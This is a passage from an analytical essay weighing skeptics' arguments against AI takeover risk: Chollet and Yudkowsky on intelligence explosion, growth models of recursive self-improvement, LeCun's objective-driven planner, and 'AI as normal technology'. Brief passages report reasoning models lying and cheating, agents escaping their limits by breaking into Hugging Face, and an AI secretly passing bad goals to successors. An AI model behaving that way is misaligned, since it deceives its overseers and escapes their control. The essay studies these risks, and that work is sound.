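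His thesis combines a narrow claim with a much broader one. The narrow claim is that enlarging a frozen text-predictor will not produce a general learner. A plain language model that did well on ARC-AGI-1 would have refuted this at any time since 2019, but so far none has. The broad claim is that language models are an "off-ramp", which implies that AGI lies in another direction and that money spent on them takes the field further from it. The evidence now goes against this. By the foundation's own account, the route to o1 began with researchers who prompted an ordinary language model to reason in steps, and OpenAI then built the technique into its models. The missing ingredient was an addition to language models, made by companies that had bet on them.

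Chollet had to a fair extent named the ingredient in advance. In the June 2024 interview, three months before OpenAI announced o1, he distinguished frozen models from ones that learn from each new puzzle, and he pointed to contestants who were already retraining small models on individual tasks.

Chollet was less accurate about the form it would take. The system he describes, which his research lab Ndea is building, has a neural network that suggests promising ideas, a separate search procedure that assembles them into a program for the problem at hand, and a growing library of reusable parts. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed shows that o3 or Astra contains such a search procedure. Astra did something similar on its own when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, writing search algorithms and planners for individual games. Chollet's supporters can call this a vindication, though supporters of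 language models can reply that the network learned to do it without anyone designing the search.

His foundation's later forecasts are harder to assess. In *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), it announced that success on ARC-AGI-3 would require new capabilities: exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. That forecast would hold whether the system with these capabilities was a better-trained language model or a new design.

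In April the foundation wrote that reasoning models were limited to subjects covered in their training where a computer could check the answers, and that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. Less than five months later, Astra learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. The forecast still holds only because it specified paradigm-shifting innovation, which winning a small game is not. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention. That is reasonable, but each change of this kind narrows the thesis that language models are a detour.

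### Whether a missing paradigm is a comfort

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the common inference that human-level AI must be far off if, as Chollet and LeCun believe, it needs another major idea. He does not claim that LLMs can reach AGI.

He reasons that because human brains are neural networks, AGI will probably use neural networks too, and probably deep learning, the method of training networks with many layers. The missing idea would then be at most about as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, or the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. To guess how long the next idea might take, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

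Under the usual form of the rule, if *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The median further wait is therefore *T*, with a 25% chance of a wait shorter than *T*/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of a comparable idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and about five. Alexander points out that believers in LLMs expect AGI in about three to five years anyway.

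He also expects the new idea to be put to use quickly. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power they now have.

Alexander acknowledges that the rule has a heavy tail, but he doesn't say how long the waits could be. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, and more than 48 for one as big as deep learning. It also estimates only when an idea of a given size will arrive, not whether it will be the right idea or whether one will be enough. His argument is therefore good against someone who is confident that AGI is remote, but poor as a forecast. Chollet, who expects AGI by the early 2030s at the latest, can accept it. It is a stronger objection to people who treat "LLMs can't get there" as a reason to stop thinking about the subject.

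Alexander also suggests that companies have plenty of untried ideas and would need only a few months to find the right one if scaling stalled. ARC's history gives some reason to doubt this. Chollet published his puzzles in 2019 and plain language models kept failing them, but the fix took about five years.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, agrees that language models will never become superintelligent but still expects disaster. The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, puts Byrnes's probability of doom at 90%. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that today's models are fairly safe for a reason that will not apply to what replaces them.

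The reason is that language models learn by imitating people. A model that learns to predict the next word in human writing also learns to produce that word, so it picks up human habits along with human knowledge. Byrnes uses the example of a difficult mathematical proof, with numbers he admits are partly made up, to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from learning to predict text. A model with random weights would write the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, and all the later training raises it to 30%. The first stage therefore raises the probability by 47 powers of ten, and the rest by about two and a half. Kind words in human writing seldom conceal a plot, so a model that copies them is probably not plotting either.

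Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to work more like a brain, learning by trial and reward without imitating anyone. It would learn about people the way it learns about everything else. If it watched a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would not come to care about Ahmed or about taking turns. Its desires would come from the reward its programmers wrote, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write one that makes a machine care about people. He also thinks this type of AI could go from looking irrelevant to far surpassing humans within about two years, using very little computing power, which would leave little time to correct mistakes.

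Much of this rests on a prediction about a technology that does not exist. Byrnes infers from the human brain that a simpler and far more efficient learning method remains to be discovered, but decades of neuroscience have not yet found it. A new paradigm might also still rely on imitating humans. The system Chollet describes begins by extracting ideas from enormous datasets, which could consist largely of human writing. LeCun's planner, which searches for the actions that best satisfy a goal, is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

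Byrnes's argument also applies to the reasoning models that led Chollet to expect AGI sooner. Much of their improvement comes from training that rewards them for reaching answers a computer can verify. Byrnes thinks this selects for success by any available means, and he cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. He thinks the more training relies on reward rather than imitation, the less reason there is to trust the resulting model. If he is right, the change that persuaded Chollet that AGI was closer also removed some of the reason to think it would be safe.

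## Human-level AI without an intelligence explosion

Chollet rejected the intelligence explosion step in the argument for takeover in 2017, eight years before he shortened his timeline. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published that December by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded, cites Chollet's essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". A copy on the Lifeboat Foundation's website is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. This milder title suits the essay better, because much of its evidence is about how self-improving systems usually behave, which can make an explosion unlikely but can't rule one out.

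Chollet argues against the idea of a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than people at solving problems in general, which would set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, accepted this description as roughly what he had meant.

### Whether intelligence is general

Chollet's first premise is that intelligence always depends on the situation. A brain works with a particular body, upbringing and culture, so improving the brain alone can't make it arbitrarily intelligent. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use the eight arms. Children who grow up without human company fail to develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later.

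He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence does not exist, and that octopuses and humans are each good at the problems of their own way of life.

Yudkowsky objects that the theorem averages over all conceivable worlds, most of which contain no patterns to learn. In the real world, he argues, some methods are more general than others. His example is predicting tosses of a possibly biased coin. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one coin and bad for most others. Another uses a rule associated with Laplace, which estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is 151/227, or about two-thirds. Within a couple of hundred tosses, this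 rule does nearly as well as the first predictor on the coin that suits it, and it also works for other coins. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails.

This answers the argument from the theorem but not the whole premise, since every learner needs some experience of its surroundings. Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience doesn't mean needing decades of it. Chollet later defined intelligence, in 2019, as efficiency in acquiring skills. By that definition, one system can be more intelligent than another over a wide range of tasks, and in the ARC-AGI-3 games a machine has already learned with fewer actions than the typical person. Someone who accepts the definition can't easily argue that there is no general ability for machines to surpass.

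### Whether brains are the bottleneck

Chollet also argues in the essay that intelligence gives people little power over their circumstances. If it did, he reasons, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world, which they don't. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. Chollet therefore expected a superhuman mind in a human body today to become no more capable than a smart contemporary person.

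In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky points out that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so differences between people are weak evidence of what a different design could do. By the same reasoning, nobody who had met only chimpanzees could have predicted a Moon landing from the cleverest of them. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that became far better than any human at the board game go after three days of playing against itself. However, go has fixed rules and the winner is known immediately, so the program never had to wait for the outside world. Its success shows that machines need not learn at a human pace, but not that they could quickly master business or war.

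Chollet's strongest premise is that no individual could build a human-level AI alone, because doing so takes a civilisation with its books, computers and accumulated science. He concludes that a single AI, like a single person, won't be able to build something better than itself. He expects AI systems to contribute to the civilisation that builds AI, but not to replace it.

Yudkowsky denies that a group always gets further than an individual. In a game against "the World", the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. People share thoughts slowly, by talking and writing, so a thousand brains are much less than a thousand times as good as one. Yudkowsky also guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still needed computers to test their ideas, progress might be 50 times faster. Chollet had written that brains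 "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which implies that the speed-up should make hardly any difference.

Both men were arguing mainly about a single mind. Today's developers run large numbers of copies of the same model, which share code, notes and tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that self-improvement could happen through a whole system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not only through one program rewriting itself. If intelligence resides in populations and their tools, as Chollet says, then a million expert-level copies are much more like a civilisation than a brain in a jar. His premise therefore counts against a lone seed AI but not against self-improvement by a large population of AIs.

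This part of the essay also fits worst with his present forecast. In 2017 he wrote of superhuman AI that people would develop "collectively over centuries", but he now expects AGI by the early 2030s at the latest. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because superhuman AI is a higher bar than AGI and the centuries could include those that have already passed. He also did not withdraw the essay's conclusion when he brought his AGI date forward, in August 2025 and afterwards. But if AI can learn new skills as efficiently as people in the next few years, his claim that an explosion won't follow rests mostly on his last premise, about how self-improving systems behave.

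### Self-improvement that doesn't run away

Chollet says feedback loops are common. Better robots build better robots, a larger empire can conquer more land, and money earns more money. He argues that such loops don't explode because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, or because rivals push back. Science is his closest comparison to a self-improving AI. It uses its own results to produce more, and society has put exponentially growing effort into it, but he thinks its progress has been roughly linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

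The most direct objection in the MIRI reply is that world economic output has grown exponentially, so people evidently find ways around bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't sustain exponential growth. It doesn't show that they would undergo an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and an explosion requires that rate to rise.

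Yudkowsky also notes that feedback loops run at very different speeds. A nuclear bomb, for example, is a feedback loop in which neutrons release more neutrons. He broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been slow, but he blames badly run human institutions and the fact that every new person has to learn everything from the beginning, which a copied AI would not have to do.

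Economists have since given Chollet's description of science some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort. But whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. The paper measures AI capability as the exponential of a benchmark index, so a straight line on the index, which someone else could call linear progress, counts as exponential growth in capability.

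The comparison with science also has a gap. A better AI program lets the same computers immediately run more or better AI researchers, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists, who take decades to raise and train. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gets by using its ability to improve itself. Determining the size of those returns requires a model.

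### A model of the loop

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to describe how ideas drive economic growth. In the version that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies to AI, with research effort written as *S*, it amounts to:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, measured as the amount of useful work a given computer can do with it.

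The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. It is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce about 1.6 times the progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, unless research effort increases.

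With human researchers, λ = 0.7 and β = 1 imply the pattern Chollet describes in science. To keep software doubling at a constant pace, a company has to multiply its research effort by about 2.7 for each doubling. If it stops hiring, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. *S* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one, so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

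Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year. If λ is 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last, so progress slows even though machines do all the work. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … ≈ 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years.

| Doublings completed | Software quality | Years taken if λ = 0.7 | Years taken if λ = 1.2 |
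|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32 times | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 30 | 5.8 |
| 20 | About a million times | 273 | 7.2 |

A λ of 1.2 exceeds the normal limit, because it implies that each extra researcher makes the others more productive. But only the difference between the exponents matters here, so a λ of 1 with a β of 0.8 gives the same column. With those values, the optimistic assumption is that ideas get harder to find somewhat more slowly than the research force grows.

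Ord suspects that no one in the field believes software will literally become infinitely good, and that the real disagreement is about how far the process goes before something stops it. In the fast case, progress reaches ten times its original pace after about seven years, by which time the software must be 100,000 times better than at the start. A skeptic can accept the equation but doubt that software has that much room to improve.

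Ord also shows that a vertical rise is impossible unless the time each pass round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. This makes Chollet's argument about bottlenecks more precise. In the fast case, the eleventh doubling takes three months, about as long as a big training run takes today. If developers couldn't shorten those runs, or improve models without them, the acceleration would be hard to sustain from around then. But that would be almost six years in, when the software is already about a thousand times better, so the bottleneck could come too late to be reassuring.

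Growth can also outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. In Ord's example, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to the logarithm of *A*, which makes *A* a double exponential in time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word "explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, while other researchers use it for any acceleration that compresses years of progress into months. The first kind is easy to reject, but Chollet's essay needs to exclude the second as well, since it would also leave people far behind in a short time.

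### How strong the loop is now

AI companies already use AI for much of their research. Anthropic, whose figures have had the most attention, reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that its models did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that share, so it needs independent checking. The company also reports finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

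These findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% took up 26% of working time and AI now does it in no time. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, AI would have to do half of the work in no time. Even that would be a single improvement, whereas a sustained loop requires each improvement to speed up the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction, noting that AI's growing role in research is not by itself evidence of such a loop.

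Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists and researchers at METR, have tried to measure the loop directly. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
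2. The gain in capability from better software. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. The extra research effort that each additional point makes possible. Nobody has measured this properly.

Since the return is about 1, each doubling of efficiency has to at least double research effort. A doubling corresponds to 4.5 points, so each point has to increase effort by roughly 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

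The calculation for recent years gives about 9% per point, based on a fourfold productivity gain spread over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

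The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the paper acknowledges. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures applied to AI researchers, each point would be worth only 2% to 4%, and the loop would be three to seven times too weak for an explosion. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reached a similar estimate of five to ten times on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. The current evidence therefore favours Chollet, and those with the highest estimates of the loop's strength agree that it has not yet passed the threshold.

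How long this will last is much less certain. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

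### Progress on the easy parts

A loop may also speed up briefly and then stall, which would look like an explosion at first. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a model that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. The computing power used by that process can fall almost to nothing, while the other process still needs as much as before. If both start out using the same amount, the total never falls by more than half. Some processes also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

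AI is likely to help most where a computer can quickly check the result. It is easy to verify that a program runs faster, but testing whether a new neural network design works at full scale requires an expensive training run. AI could therefore improve very fast at programming and mathematics, but much more slowly at work that requires judgement or contact with the physical world. According to the paper, such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one.

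This is the modern form of Chollet's bottleneck premise, and a better one than his comparisons with empires and investments. But the bottleneck might not last, because a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which could spread its progress to everything else. In Chollet's own terms, such a discovery would bring AGI closer.

### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that governments should prepare for one. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. The paper repeatedly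 describes its supporting evidence as preliminary, as does the summary on GovAI's page.

The paper considers what would happen once AI could do all AI research, citing estimates of the return to research of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. In the model above, the return is λ divided by β, so the slow case had a return of 0.7 and the fast case 1.2, the bottom of this range. If the return stayed within the range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The same change takes seven years in the fast case above, which has a lower return than most of the range and a slower start.

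Cunningham and colleagues take the return to be about 1. With full automation, that is the boundary between accelerating and fading progress, so a modest error in either direction changes the outcome. The estimates come from a few years of data in which companies were adding researchers and computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow the process down, and Chollet would recognise all of them:

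- Diminishing returns, which the estimates above are supposed to capture.
- Computing power and data. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they have to.
- Tasks that AI can't do. The paper relies here on a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation could overcome them, and acknowledges that there are no good data on which tasks these will be.
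- Processes that simply take time, mainly training runs.

The case for computing power as a bottleneck is probably the strongest. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models, which suggests that experiments already limit what researchers can do. More automated researchers would compete for the same machines. Some software improvements may also need bigger computers to become useful. Both points count against the model above, which lets AI research effort grow without more hardware.

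Forecasters have been cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because the successor could be only slightly better and take as long to build as its predecessor, which is the slow case in the model.

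### Takeover without an explosion

If Chollet is right and AI reaches human level without an intelligence explosion, much of the argument for takeover becomes weaker. As Ord explains, rapid self-improvement would let AI capabilities advance faster than safety research, and large jumps between models would prevent society from learning from moderately powerful ones. Rapid self-improvement would also widen the gap between the leading system and its rivals, which is how Bostrom's lone superintelligence would most likely arise. With slower progress, other AI systems would have a chance to counter one that misbehaves.

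But some of the dangers come from automating research, however fast it goes. An AI with bad goals that helps build its successors could secretly pass those goals on to them. Chan and colleagues argue that if people do less of the work, they lose the opportunity and the skill to find problems. This could also happen in the slow case, where each doubling takes longer than the last but machines still do all the research. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 also escaped their limits without an explosion, though escaping a test is very far from taking over.

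AI systems can also gain power through numbers, without superior intelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that if an expert-level AI researcher needed as much computing power as today's models, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them. That many systems could be dangerous even if none were far more capable than a human expert. Carlsmith's argument concerns a similar situation, in which many badly aligned agents are spread through the economy.

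Progress might be fast even without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once it can effectively substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if there is no software feedback loop, companies stop building bigger training runs, and algorithms improve more slowly than today. The main reason is that the total amount of AI work is growing so fast. A summary by Forethought, their research organisation, puts the growth at more than twentyfold a year. At about 4.5-fold a year, half that rate on a logarithmic scale, the total would still grow about three-million-fold in ten years.

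More research labour does not bring proportionally more progress, as the low value of λ in the slow case shows. Many discoveries also depend on experiments that more thinking can't speed up, which is one of Kelly's objections. A century of progress in a decade is therefore best treated as a claim about what AI researchers could do if laboratories and factories kept up. But if even a third of it came true, governments would have to deal with new weapons and new forms of automation at a pace they have never experienced, and this would be consistent with skepticism about an intelligence explosion.

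Total takeover risk is the risk from scenarios with an intelligence explosion plus the risk from scenarios without one. With invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an explosion is 2%, and that the chance of takeover is 25% if there is an explosion and 1% if there isn't. Scenarios with an explosion then contribute 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%, and scenarios without one contribute 0.98 × 0.01, or almost 1%. In this example, two-thirds of the risk comes from scenarios in which skeptics about an explosion are right. Lowering the chance of an explosion from 2% to zero would reduce the total only from about 1.5% to 1%.

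Chollet can therefore conclude that takeover is very unlikely only if its probability is also low without an intelligence explosion. He comes closest to arguing for this in his essay when he claims that "antagonistic processes" arise in response to any self-improving system and suppress it. Companies, governments and other AI systems would presumably resist an AI that tried to seize control. Yudkowsky objects that intelligent agents look for ways around obstacles and often find them. A capable AI can adapt to whatever people do to contain it, but will try to only if its goals conflict with theirs.

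## Intelligence without goals of its own

Chollet doubts that a highly intelligent machine would have any goals unless its designers gave it some. Of his reasons for dismissing takeover, this one depends least on when AGI arrives, because if AGI is only a tool, arriving sooner would not give it goals.

### Chollet's pathfinder

Chollet's fullest argument that intelligence has no goals of its own came in June 2024, when the physicist Sean Carroll asked him on a podcast about the threat of AI taking over the world. According to the transcript on Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, Chollet called intelligence "just a pathfinding ability". He relied on his usual definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning, which doesn't mention goals. He gave Patel the same definition that month in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

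A phone's route planner, for example, can find the fastest way to any address in the country without having a goal of going there, and a planner ten times better would be no more likely to start a trip on its own.

Chollet said engineers would have to "engineer the danger very deliberately" to make a machine that threatened people. They would have to let it perceive and act without a human in between, and give it its own values and the power to set its own goals unsupervised. He added that such a machine would start to be dangerous even before anyone made it intelligent. He does think people could use AGI for bad purposes, just as they can use energy for clean power or for a bomb. In *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he repeated that intelligence is a tool.

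Like Chollet, Bostrom separates intelligence from goals in his orthogonality thesis. But he infers that a very capable machine could have terrible goals, while Chollet infers that it need not have any. Yoshua Bengio, who worries about losing control of AI, told Fortune (2026) that he is now very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He reached that view through work at LawZero, the organisation he set up, so for him the absence of hidden goals is something engineers have to achieve. Chollet expects AI to have no goals unless engineers deliberately add them.

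Whether people will give very capable machines autonomous goals is mostly a commercial question. Chollet asked Carroll why anyone would want to. One answer is that a program that books a trip and rearranges everything when a flight is cancelled is worth more than one that only plans it. The engineering can also be simple. A short program can turn a capable model from a tool into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step, carrying that step out and reporting the result back. Chollet's own ARC-AGI-3 games require a machine to infer a goal, which is different from choosing one but uses many of the same abilities.

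Instrumental convergence applies to goals that people assign as much as to goals that a machine develops itself. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that AI systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them, and that they may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. Chollet's argument is strong against the risk that machines will spontaneously develop ambitions, but it applies much less to obedient machines with badly chosen instructions.

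He has seen a milder form of that second problem. In a 2019 conversation with Lex Fridman (Swell AI, *Transcript for François Chollet*), he complained that recommendation algorithms maximise engagement, with very bad side effects. He expected "loss function engineer" to become a job title for someone who decides what a learning system should optimise.

His answer to Carroll also relied on AGI being far off. The first reason he gave was that AGI did not exist and nothing then available led to it. He thought it rather pointless to plan for something unknown, and expected real progress on handling AGI once people started to have it. That attitude was reasonable while AGI seemed remote, but he said all this before he shortened his timeline, and the case for waiting is now much weaker. The shorter timeline does not affect the claim that intelligence is a tool.

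### LeCun's planner

LeCun also separates intelligence from goals, but he wants to build machines that have goals and thinks engineers can choose safe ones. He described how in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Such a machine would be fairly close to what Chollet called a bad idea, a machine with built-in values and the freedom to act on them. The two skeptics therefore don't share an argument against takeover risk.

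LeCun calls the approach objective-driven AI. The machine estimates the current state of the world, and a component called the actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action. A cost module then gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is. The actor keeps revising the sequence to make the total as low as it can, the machine carries out the first action or two, and the cycle starts again. In the notation of a lecture that LeCun (2022) gave that spring, the world model computes

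s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

and the actor looks for the actions a[0], a[1], … that minimise the sum of the costs C(s[t]).

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training can't alter it, and covers things like damage to the machine and breaches of fixed rules. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. The guardrails belong in the hard-wired part. LeCun said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* in 2023 that a system with the right fixed objectives "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks them.

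Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring coffee to the sofa while a toddler plays on the floor in between. With invented numbers, each second of delay costs 1 point, and bringing a hot drink within a metre of a child costs 1,000. The world model predicts how long each plan will take and how likely it is to break the rule:

| Plan | Seconds | Chance of breaking the rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
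| Walk straight across | 20 | 100% | 1,020 |
| Go round the table | 35 | 2% | 55 |
| Wait until a parent picks up the child | 60 | 0% | 60 |

The robot goes round the table. If the chance of the child crawling into its path were 3%, that plan would have a penalty of 65 and the robot would wait. This approach has an advantage over a list of permitted movements because the designers didn't have to foresee this particular room.

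But the guardrail is only as reliable as the prediction. If the world model puts the risk at 2% when it is 20%, the robot may scald the child while obeying its rule according to its own estimate. Making the rule absolute doesn't solve the problem, because hardly any route through a house with a toddler has zero risk. A robot that accepted no risk would seldom carry coffee, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

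LeCun's lecture slides describe a second way of acting, in which the machine trains a faster policy to imitate the good actions it found through careful planning, much as a person forms a habit. A machine that acts from this policy no longer scores each plan before moving. It is therefore no longer guaranteed "by construction" to follow the rule, because the policy may not have learned it properly. Engineers could add a check on the outputs, though this would slow the machine somewhat.

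### The wish to dominate

LeCun also argued, in a 2019 *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, that people expect intelligent machines to seek power because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have this drive because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are intelligent and largely solitary, and LeCun says they have no desire to dominate anybody. He is probably right that machines will not inherit this urge by default, although language models learn from the writing of humans, who do have it. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on this urge.

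### Making it safe the way engineers made jets safe

LeCun's favourite comparison is with aircraft. In June 2023 he told the BBC that someone in 1930 could not have imagined how to make a turbojet safe, yet jets became extremely reliable. Verdict quotes him as saying of dangerous designs that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". He told TIME that nobody would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful adjustment.

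The comparison is fair to a point. If nobody has designed a superintelligent machine, the fact that nobody can yet explain how to make one safe proves little. But TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind aviation safety. Societies tolerated those deaths because each crash was a limited disaster, and investigators could examine the wreckage and improve the next plane. Nobody would be in a position to investigate an AI takeover. The analogy therefore holds only if AI's failures are small and visible while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

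"Don't build it" also works only if every company that could build the machine notices the danger and holds back. David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects that safety from existential risk is a common good, which companies tend to provide too little of. A company that delays a product to make it safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun rejected calls by Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun called an AI world takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He said today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces existing knowledge. He said AI advances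 gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule over people.

The remark about today's AI can't reassure anyone about 2035. His exception is also large, because much of AI research is mathematics and software. The claim about gradual progress matters more, since gradual progress would give engineers the time that the jet analogy requires. The feedback loop in AI research has been weak so far, which supports this claim, but the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that abilities in one area can arrive abruptly.

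### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the most developed version of this engineering view. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is not "akin to a separate species", and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal too. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise how to treat it. Kapoor was still presenting the argument in January 2026, in Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026).

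Their argument about speed relies on a distinction Narayanan draws, in slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, between invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, a code editor that uses one is an innovation, and diffusion happens more slowly, as people adopt the editor and change how they work. He stresses the big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Someone who accepts this can expect AGI by 2030 without expecting the world to change much that year. Slow diffusion would give people time to find faults in minor uses before they trusted the system with major ones.

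According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens, the two authors favour policies that build resilience. They think drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal. That is a serious point against the worried side, whose remedies have drawbacks.

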